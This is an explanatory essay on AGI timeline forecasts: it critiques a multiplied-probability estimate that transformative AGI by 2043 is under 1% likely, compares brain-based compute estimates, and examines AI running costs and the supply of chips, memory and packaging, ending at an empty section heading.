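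The same thing can happen with AGI. Suppose there is an even chance that good algorithms arrive early, which leaves time for everything else, and an even chance that they arrive late. Three later steps each succeed with a probability of 90 per cent if the algorithms are early and 10 per cent if they are late. Considered alone, each step has a 50 per cent chance, and someone who multiplies the three gets 12.5 per cent. The correct answer is

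0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.365, or 36.5 per cent.

Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same answer if the forecaster estimates them correctly. The first step has a 50 per cent chance. Its success suggests that the algorithms came early, which raises the chance of the second step to 82 per cent and the third to 89 per cent. But the later estimates have to rise a lot, and it is hard to imagine a world where several surprising things have already happened and then judge what would happen next.

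Sanders insisted that he and Allyn-Feuer had made their estimates conditional on the earlier steps. Some of these estimates differ considerably from their unconditional ones, and the adjustments do not all favour AGI. For example, they think a world close to transformative AGI would face a higher risk from engineered pandemics. Sanders also answered the charge of overconfidence. Their individual estimates run from 16 to 95 per cent, and he sees the low overall probability they get by multiplying them as the result of uncertainty about many steps. In his view, it is the critic who has to be very confident about several of them.

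That defence works only if the uncertainties are mostly independent. In the example with early and late algorithms, a person can be quite unsure about every step and still reach 36.5 per cent, because every step depends on the same unknown. In the paper, when the algorithms arrive affects every later step, and the computing power each AGI needs affects at least two. The estimates may fully account for these connections, but nobody can check this from the numbers alone.

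The critic's second complaint is that success in one area can make up for failure in another, which better conditioning would not address. If five unrelated quantities each have an even chance of being above their own average, the chance that all five are is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. But the chance that their total is above average is still one half (if high and low values are equally likely), because a large surplus in one can cover shortfalls in the others. If AGI needs the total to be high, requiring success in every part makes it look far too unlikely.

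This complaint applies to some steps more than others. The running-cost step already combines software and hardware, so unusually good algorithms can compensate for disappointing chips, as the critic acknowledged. But if the definition of AGI includes nearly all physical work, cheap computing cannot replace a robot's hands. Limiting the definition to desk work would remove the robot step, but the product of the probabilities would rise only from 0.4 to about 0.7 per cent if the other nine figures stayed the same.

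### Could an expensive AGI speed up the factories?

An AGI that costs $1,000 an hour would fail the running-cost test, but it might still be worth using to design chips, improve algorithms or plan factories. The critic doubts that physical tasks will be extremely hard to automate, but argues that if they are, this would become the main path to AGI. AI systems could learn research and development at least as fast as people do, work at ten times human speed and automate much of the research on hardware and software. That research would then help to automate physical labour. On this view, the earlier steps in the table partly cause the later ones, so the later steps should have much higher probabilities.

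Sanders agreed that AI capable of cheap research could accelerate progress enormously, but he disagreed about the size of the effect and said that the estimates already allow for faster progress and greater investment. Even with superhuman AGI, he did not expect the world to move away from semiconductor transistors within 15 years. In another exchange, the defence of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* was that an AGI cannot help build the computers needed to train it. If training the first AGI takes between 3 × 10^30 and 3 × 10^35 operations, somebody has to build that capacity beforehand. Only earlier, weaker systems can help, and experience with them gave little reason to expect very rapid growth in the construction of fabs and power plants.

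The logic is sound, but the argument's strength depends on the training estimate. The lower of the two figures is more than 100,000 times the 2.6 × 10^25 operations of a training run about the size of GPT-4o's. If AGI needs much less than that, it arrives before the great expansion of factories and has years to help with it. AGI's weaker predecessors have also become more useful than they were in 2023. METR's finding that AI assistance has sped up progress at Anthropic supports the critic's claim about research, but it does not show that AI can speed up the construction of fabs or power plants.

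Sanders considers ordinary AGI by 2043 "much, much" more likely than transformative AGI, and the estimates for transformative AGI rise steeply after that date. He guessed, without much thought, about 3 per cent for 2053, and the paper gives 41 per cent for 2100. He said the ten years after 2043 would help greatly because they leave time to build fabs, collect training data and recover from setbacks. The argument therefore depends on how fast industry can progress. Someone who thinks AI will compress ten years of industrial progress into three could accept most of the steps and still reject the paper's 0.4 per cent estimate for 2043.

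### The result with other values

The alternatives below are illustrations, not anyone's forecasts. The moderate set moves partway towards the critic's view but keeps the paper's five derailment figures. The optimistic set raises the probability of every step and halves the risk of each derailment.

| Step | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Moderate set | Optimistic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 80% | 95% |
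| Fast learning | 40% | 90% | 95% |
| Running cost | 16% | 50% | 90% |
| Robots | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Chips and power | 46% | 70% | 80% |
| No derailment (five steps combined) | 38% | 38% | 64% |
| **Result** | **0.4%** | **7%** | **33%** |

The result depends heavily on judgements about which reasonable people could disagree. The moderate set contains no extreme figures, but its result is about 18 times the original. The optimistic set still gives only a one in three chance, because multiplying ten probabilities together gives a much lower number, even when each is 80 or 90 per cent.

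Among the physical steps, running cost has by far the largest effect. If cheap operation were certain and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' other nine estimates stayed the same, the overall probability would rise from 0.4 to 2.5 per cent. If sufficient production of chips and power were certain instead, it would rise to 0.9 per cent, and if capable robots were, to 0.7 per cent. Running cost has the most room to rise because its estimate is only 16 per cent, and that estimate also has the weakest support. If AGI needed so little computing that neither running cost nor the supply of chips and power was an obstacle, the overall probability would be 5.4 per cent, more than 13 times the original, even with the same estimate for robots.

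## How much computing power would AGI need?

Whether computing power will limit AGI depends on how much AGI needs. Suppose chip makers and power companies could support a training run of 10^29 FLOP by 2030. That would be ample if AGI took 10^27 FLOP to train, but far too little if it took 10^35. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask how much compute will exist at a given date and how it will translate into capabilities. They think past trends are a fair guide to the first question, but call the second "hard to answer".

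As long as computing power grows quickly, even a large error in the estimate of how much AGI needs changes its arrival date only modestly. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a requirement ten times higher than estimated would delay AGI by 20 months, and one a million times higher would delay it by ten years. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the delays would be 3.3 years and 20 years.

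Training an AI and running it also take very different amounts of computing power. One image-recognition program from the 2010s used about 10^10 FLOP to classify a photograph, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much. Even if an AGI needed little computing power to run, training one might remain impossible for decades.

### The brain as a yardstick

The human brain is the only known system that can do everything AGI would have to do, so forecasters have long used it to estimate how much computing power AGI would need. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both predicted when computers would match the brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his Open Philanthropy report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020).

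Carlsmith's main method is to count the signals that pass between nerve cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a signal crosses each one between 0.1 and 2 times a second on average. That makes 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs between one and a hundred FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith finds this range plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

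Carlsmith also tried other methods. One takes a part of the brain whose function machines can already approximate, such as the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Another sets an upper bound using the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically needed to erase information. He gives the estimate based on the visual cortex less weight, partly because nobody is sure what that region does.

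All of this rests on a limited understanding of the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

FLOP per second also leaves out memory, as Carlsmith acknowledges. A brain-sized model that stored one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would fill the memory of 1,250 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Those chips could do far more arithmetic than one copy needs, so the owner would want to run several hundred copies on them at once. Sharing the chips could make each copy cheap, even though running a single copy would be very expensive.

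### Why two brain estimates differ by a factor of 100,000 or more

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the brain's computing power at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, which is 100,000 to a million times Carlsmith's central figure. The two estimates use similar numbers of synapses and similar firing rates. Nearly all the difference comes from how much computing each signal is assumed to require, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put at 1 million to 10 million FLOP.

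Carlsmith found the same division among the experts he interviewed. Some start from simple models of nerve cells that have had some success, and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary. Others start from the full chemical complexity of the cell and ask for evidence before leaving any of it out. Since the evidence is weak, an expert's starting point largely determines their answer.

The table converts each estimate into Nvidia H800 chips running at 30 per cent of their peak and renting for $2 an hour.

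| Estimate | FLOP per second | Chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 0.03 | $0.07 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10^15 | 3.4 | $7 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 340 | $670 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low end | 10^20 | 340,000 | $670,000 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high end | 10^21 | 3.4 million | $6.7 million |

At these prices, $25 an hour buys about 3.7 × 10^15 FLOP per second. That is already enough for Carlsmith's central estimate, but his high estimate requires 27 times as much, and the other estimate requires at least 27,000 times as much. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year over the long run. At that rate, hardware improvements alone would close the 27-fold gap in about eight years and a 27,000-fold gap in about 25.

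Whether there are enough chips also depends on how much computing power it takes to match a human brain. Ten million H800s could run about 3 million brain equivalents if each needs 10^15 FLOP per second, but only about 30 if each needs 10^20. Existing factories could therefore support a large AI workforce at the lower estimate but not at the higher one.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give about a 20 per cent chance to a thousandfold improvement over the brain, which would bring their lower figure down to 10^17, the top of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible. An outcome they consider fairly lucky would therefore be pessimistic by his estimate. Adopting his range would mean considerably raising their 16 per cent for running cost, which would also raise the result of their ten-step calculation. Although Carlsmith's numbers do not rule theirs out, his range seems the better guide because much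 of a synapse's chemistry may have nothing to do with computing, as the critic on the forum pointed out.

### From a brain to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his work to estimate how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. This is a different target from AGI. She assumed that such a model would need about 10^16 FLOP per second to run, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because human designs would probably be less efficient than nature's.

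Her formula for training is

training FLOP = (FLOP per second of experience) × (seconds per lesson) × (number of lessons).

A lesson lasts as long as the model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did, which is about a second for predicting the next word of a text but might be years for running a company. The number of lessons a model needs rises with its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Cotra estimated from earlier experiments that a model needs about 1,700 × parameters^0.8 lessons.

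She illustrated this with a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. If the model has 3 billion parameters, uses 10^11 FLOP per second and needs an hour for each lesson, training takes

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Cotra expected a transformative model to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, but was very unsure how long each training task would need to be. She therefore estimated the computing power separately for short, medium and long tasks, made three more estimates from other biological starting points, and gave each of the six a weight.

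| Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity over one human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized model, short lessons (about half a minute) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, lessons of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized model, medium lessons (about nine hours) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized model, long lessons (about a year) | 10^38 | 15% |
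| All animal brain activity since nerve cells evolved | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime estimate shows how much the figures depend on judgement. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second would perform 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, mainly because machines need much more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, for example, learned from about 3,000 years' worth of reading. She then raised the median again, because a company would probably have built transformative AI already if so little compute were enough.

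To get a date, she estimated when someone could afford the training run, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and algorithms that need less compute. Epoch AI gives the model's median date as 2052.

### AI that speeds up its own arrival

Cotra's model largely leaves out the help AI can give to research before it becomes transformative. Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, added it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, AI takes over a growing share of mental work as training compute rises, including some chip and algorithm design. Better chips and algorithms then allow more capable AI, which takes over more of the work.

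Davidson's central guess was that training AI able to do all mental work would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that training AI able to do a fifth of it would take 10,000 times less. He thought the step from a fifth to everything would probably take about three years. If effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows tenfold a year, it takes four years to grow by a factor of 10,000. If AI doubles the pace after the first two years, the rest takes one year instead of two, making three in total.

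These models are now mainly of historical interest, and the forecast dates have moved closer. In her 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander credits her with foreseeing the AI boom but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. He says most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on compute now centre on the 2030s.

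One reason for the change is a different assumption about software progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every two or three years, whereas Genewein and colleagues assume they cut it to a third every year. A forecast can therefore start from a roughly correct estimate of the brain's computing power and still be wrong by decades about when AGI arrives.

### The assumed link between brains and AGI

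The main objection to this approach is that nobody has shown that AGI's computing needs have much to do with the brain's. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) discusses Cotra's report and Yudkowsky's case against it. Yudkowsky argues that a machine built on different principles will use computing differently, so the brain's total is weak evidence of how much the machine will need. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use that figure to forecast AGI.

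Carlsmith himself makes a more limited version of the point. His figures describe hardware that would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to create. They do not imply that a computer with 10^15 FLOP per second will think.

Cotra's comparison with animals shows how loose the connection is between computing power and capability. Her framework implies that the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She did not find this obviously inconsistent with what the models could do. But GPT-3 could write a passable essay and could not navigate to a flower as a bee does, so it is hard to say what would have counted as inconsistent.

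In the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, the blogger Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard, but argues that the method can help show which dates are too early or too late to be likely, even if it cannot pick out a year. The evolution estimate is a good example, because it would be surprising if researchers, who can aim directly at the abilities they want, needed as much computing as hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game *StarCraft*, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which by Cotra's figures is less than all the world's animal brains perform in a second.

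Brain-based estimates have weaknesses even as bounds on the computing power AGI would need. If somebody finds a much better algorithm, AGI could need less than the lowest estimate. The upper bound is also uncertain, because more computing power doesn't help if nobody knows what to train.

### What existing models show

Another approach starts from existing AI. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020, 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra that December. Its figures for GPT-4.5's chip numbers and training times imply roughly 1 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, if the chips were as fast as H800s and ran at 30 per cent of their peak speed.

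GPT-4's training took about 20 times as much computing as Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, but GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs. A lifetime's worth of computing was therefore not enough for AGI with the methods of 2023, though it might be enough with other methods.

The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 do not publish their training compute, and there are no estimates for these models comparable to Epoch AI's for GPT-4. Extrapolating the fourfold to fivefold yearly growth for three years from Gemini Ultra would give 3 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest runs of December 2026. A particular model can easily depart from this trend, as GPT-5 did with its smaller final training run.

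There is much better evidence of what recent AI can do. Genewein and colleagues report that AI helped move a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and that it found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted repairs for them. They also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch of work. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, AI reached this level with far less than the 3 × 10^34 FLOP to which Cotra gave the most weight. But her figures assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold every year for six years, 6 × 10^27 FLOP would be equivalent to about 4 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, still less than her estimate for short lessons.

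This is some evidence that AGI for desk work needs less training compute than Cotra thought, but it doesn't show how much less. The compute used to train existing models is only a rough minimum, because the abilities they still lack might take ten times more compute, a million times more, or a new idea and hardly any more compute.

Running a current model may also take fairly little computing power. A simple neural network performs about two FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. If a model uses 10^12 parameters for each token and writes 100 tokens a second, it performs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a fifth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. This example is only illustrative, because companies keep the sizes of their leading models secret.

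### What an hour of AI work costs

Prices give a more direct view of running costs. Suppose a provider charges $20 per million output tokens, and its model writes 100 tokens a second. In an hour, the model writes 360,000 tokens, which cost

0.36 million × $20 = $7.20.

This price is close to the $7 for Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power only by coincidence. It shows that a model can work continuously for well under $25 an hour, but no model at that price can do everything a person can, so it doesn't show that AGI would meet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' condition.

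The $7.20 also leaves out input tokens, the text that the model reads. An AI agent working on a large program may read far more than it writes. At $4 per million input tokens, reading 5 million in an hour adds $20, for a total of $27.20. Providers often charge less for text that the model has recently processed, so the same hour could cost much less.

A provider may set its list price far above what each token costs to produce, or below cost to win customers. A shortage of chips could also raise the price even if the computing needed for each token stayed the same.

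An hour of generating tokens is not equivalent to an hour of human work either. Suppose a model spends ten minutes on a task that takes a person an hour, and succeeds half the time. Each attempt costs $1.20, so each success costs $2.40 on average. If somebody earning $60 an hour has to spend 15 minutes checking each attempt, the average cost per success rises to $32.40, including $30 for checking. Another task might need 20 copies of the model working together for an hour. With the same success rate and no checking, each success would cost $288 on average.

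Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software cut the compute cost of a given AI task at least fourfold a year, and they cite studies in which the price of reaching a given test score fell 5-fold to 13-fold a year. At fourfold a year, work that costs $1,000 an hour would fall below $25 in under three years. But these figures are for tasks that AI can already do. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AI might need much more compute, in which case the first AGI could be expensive even while older models become almost free.

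## Can enough AI chips be made?

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Nobody knows whether AGI needs more than that, but there is good evidence on how fast the total is growing and what limits its growth.

Epoch AI uses the H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, as a unit of supply. It divides the number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. (Eight-bit numbers are less precise than the 16-bit numbers behind the chip speeds in earlier examples, and an H100 processes them twice as fast.)

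### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips, but other companies make them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes a chain of suppliers in which at most three companies dominate each step.

Chipmaking begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print with it. ASML's output therefore limits how many advanced production lines can open, but buildings seem to be the tighter limit for now. The machines stand in clean rooms because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the years it takes to build clean rooms as a main reason chip production responds slowly to demand.

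TSMC uses these machines to make logic wafers and cuts each wafer into dies, the parts of a chip that do the calculating. The company makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. From 2014 to 2023, its wafer capacity grew by only 8 per cent a year, while its investment grew by 15 per cent a year. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that capacity could grow by 27 per cent a year if TSMC raised its investment by 50 per cent a year.

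The supply of AI chips has grown much faster than that because AI uses only a small share of the wafers, and AI companies can outbid the makers of phones, personal computers and other products for the rest. This kind of growth is getting harder. TSMC's lines for 3-nanometre chips, which include the newest AI chips, ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025. By the end of the year they ran at or above 100 per cent, partly because TSMC was delaying maintenance.

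An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory dies stacked so that data can reach the logic die quickly. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They ship it to TSMC, which mounts the memory and logic side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. TSMC was packaging about 14,500 wafers a month in December 2023 and expected to reach about 34,000 a month by December 2024. It planned to expand packaging by 60 per cent a year through 2026.

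The table compares the three components. The shares are Epoch AI's estimates of how much of the world's supply Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in 2025, and the growth rates come from its 2024 study.

| Component | Main suppliers | Share used by the four designers | Expected growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC | About 12% | 5 to 20% a year |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90% | 45% a year |
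| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Over 90% | 60% a year |

A finished chip needs logic, memory and packaging, so whichever is scarcest limits production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory after TSMC expanded packaging capacity. Epoch AI expects logic wafers to constrain production more over the next few years, as Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to the crowded 3-nanometre lines.

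### The memory shortage

China was a major buyer of HBM until the end of 2024. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there that December, just before new American export controls cut off sales. American demand more than replaced the lost sales, and the four designers took nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025. Memory rose from 52 per cent of their spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63 per cent by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

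The shortage has spread to ordinary memory, because the same factories make it and HBM, and a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer space as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. CNAS reports that some memory prices rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025, and that analysts expect the world's smartphone market to shrink by 13 per cent in 2026 as a result.

Memory makers were badly placed to respond because they were losing money in 2023 and 2024 and had cut their investment in new factories. The industry has repeatedly built too much capacity in good years, and the bankruptcies that followed have reduced the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. Engineers have made little progress over the past decade in fitting more memory onto each wafer, so raising output now depends mostly on building more factories.

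Each new AI chip also carries more memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and its B300 has 288. Suppose HBM output grows by 60 per cent in a year, somewhat faster than in the table, and each chip carries 40 per cent more. The number of chips can then grow by a factor of only

1.6 / 1.4 ≈ 1.14, or 14 per cent.

If each chip is also 1.6 times as fast as its predecessor, the average yearly gain since 2015, the computing power sold each year grows about 1.8-fold. Actual growth has been faster, partly because memory makers have converted production from ordinary memory to HBM. They cannot keep doing that for long, because AI already accounts for most of the demand for this family of memory, and giving AI all of the supply would less than double its share. Chip designers could put less memory in each chip, but the chips would then be worse at running large models.

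Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027. SK Hynix's chief executive has said it could last until 2030, and Micron's expects supply to fall well short of demand "for the foreseeable future". Both companies benefit when customers believe this and sign long contracts, and earlier memory shortages ended in gluts. But customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its lithography machines, which suggests they don't expect memory to be plentiful within a year.

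### Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI asked how large a training run would be technically feasible by 2030, leaving aside whether anyone would pay for it. The largest runs were growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate they would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, roughly the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. At 30 per cent of that speed, 20 million of them would finish the run in a little over six months:

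(2 × 10^29) / (20 million × 2 × 10^15 × 0.30) ≈ 1.7 × 10^7 seconds, or 193 days.

Epoch AI also estimated almost 20 million chips. It assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so the total supply would have to be about 100 million.

To check whether chip makers could produce that many, Epoch AI started with TSMC's output of advanced wafers, which it put at 100,000 to 330,000 a month and growing by 5 to 20 per cent a year. That gives 10 to 37 million wafers in total by 2030, of which about a fifth would become AI chips. Output of AI dies would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year, in line with plans for packaging and memory. One developer would hold 10 to 40 per cent of the chips and train on about 80 per cent of its share for two to nine months.

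Epoch AI's median estimate was that a single developer would have 100 million H100 equivalents for training, five times the number needed. Epoch AI made similar estimates for the other possible obstacles.

| Possible obstacle | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power for one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power for sites spread across the United States | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
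| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, with power likely to be the first limit and chips the second. At the low end of its range for chips, though, the largest possible run would be half that size.

The study assumes that developers would use 80 per cent of their chips for training. If that means the final training run, the share now looks much too high. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI show that final runs took less than a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024. A company could still concentrate its chips on one very large run, but it would have to give up a great deal of research and many paying customers. The study is therefore better evidence of what would be possible than of what companies will do.

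### What has happened since

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 came into wide use and companies rushed to follow ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. It may only reflect a pause between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its Rubin chips when the data ended.

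This is close to what the 2024 study implied. If the number of dies grows by 30 to 100 per cent a year and chips become 1.6 times as fast, the computing power sold grows 2.1-fold to 3.2-fold. (The match is only rough, because some of the gain in speed comes from putting more silicon in each chip.)

The total is also well on its way to 100 million. The world's stock of about 20 million H100 equivalents had tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of them were new that year. Growth of 2.5-fold would bring sales to about 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, and the total would pass 100 million before the end of 2027. Suppose instead that sales stop growing after 2026. Four years at 33 million would still bring the total to

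20 + (4 × 33) ≈ 150 million by the end of 2029,

if the old chips all kept working. A developer with a fifth of them would have 30 million, more than the 20 million it needs. Chip production therefore looks unlikely to rule out a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. If AGI needs 10^32 FLOP or more, this says little about when the chips for it will exist.

Single data centres have grown even faster. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. xAI's Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100 equivalents, and Meta's Prometheus held it in May 2026 with 760,000. Under construction plans, Meta's Hyperion would reach 3.7 million in January 2028. If the record then kept doubling every seven months, one site would have 20 million by the middle of 2029. But no site can grow faster than the world's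 supply indefinitely, and a few giant sites can set records while total output grows more slowly.

Known training runs are much further from the target. The largest, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 400 times larger. Developers would reach that size in late 2029 if their largest runs grew fourfold a year, or in early 2032 if they grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales. To keep up fourfold growth, developers have to put a growing share of the world's chips into their largest runs.

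### Growing by taking a larger share

A developer's computing power is the world's total multiplied by the developer's share, so it can grow faster than the total while that share is rising. Suppose a developer starts with 8 per cent of a world total of 20 million H100 equivalents. The total grows 2.5-fold a year, and the developer's share rises to 25 per cent over three years and then stays there.

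| Year | World total (millions) | Company's share | Company's total (millions) | Company's growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8% | 1.6 | |
| 1 | 50 | 11.7% | 5.8 | 3.7-fold |
| 2 | 125 | 17.1% | 21 | 3.7-fold |
| 3 | 313 | 25% | 78 | 3.7-fold |
| 4 | 781 | 25% | 195 | 2.5-fold |

Over the first three years the world's total grows almost 16-fold and the company's 49-fold. The company grows about 3.1 times as much because its share rises from 8 to 25 per cent, a gain it can make only once. To keep growing 3.7-fold a year, it would need 37 per cent of the world's chips in year 4, 53 per cent in year 5, 78 per cent in year 6 and 114 per cent in year 7.

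The starting point is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million. OpenAI's chips were about 9 per cent of all those sold by then and 10 to 15 per cent of those running in data centres. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

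In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80 per cent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as world supply. For fourfold growth to continue, spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI begins to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

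Funding is already tight. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To keep increasing spending at that pace, the companies would need to borrow, find new investors or earn much more from AI.

The four AI chip designers used about 12 per cent of advanced logic wafers in 2025, so taking the rest could increase their supply about eightfold. Any further growth would have to wait for new factories.

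### Too few chips to run the models

Chips are also needed to run finished models, and demand for that seems to be growing faster than supply. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated how many tokens per second the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters whose design is public. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

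To write a token, a rack of 72 chips has to read the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory, which takes nearly a millisecond. It can write the next token for hundreds of users in the same pass, so it serves them in batches. It also has to fetch a record of each user's conversation, and reading long prompts takes a lot of calculation. Emberson and Sevilla estimated the time for each stage as either the time to calculate or the time to move the data, whichever was longer. They then compared their predictions with 111 real tests and lowered the predicted speeds, because the chips achieved about 65 per cent of their peak calculating speed and 30 per cent of their peak memory speed.

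They found that the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion if it contained 25,000, and 500 million if it contained 128,000. AI agents working on large programs make the longest requests, so they use up capacity fastest. As companies install more and better chips, capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year.

Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens that Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, and by one estimate, so has the total for all providers. Emberson and Sevilla also calculated that if every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta may, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

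With medium-length requests, capacity of 6 billion is 1.5 to 30 times that demand. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the ratio of capacity to demand shrinks by a factor of 2.9 a year. Demand would then catch up with capacity between five months and a little over three years after the end of 2025. With the longest requests, demand may already have caught up.

Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge that this rests on weak data. They do not know whether the growth in tokens comes from large models or small ones, and price changes have affected how much people use. Small models also keep improving, so they can do work that used to need a large one. Rental prices are firmer evidence of a shortage. An hour on an H100 normally gets cheaper as newer chips appear, but CNAS found that it cost more in spring 2026 than several years earlier.

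Newer data suggest that capacity for agents is growing faster than Emberson and Sevilla assumed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a November 2026 figure of 4.6-fold growth in a year, based on an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. These matter more for long requests than raw calculating speed. This is still less than half the apparent growth in demand.

### Do chips limit AI now?

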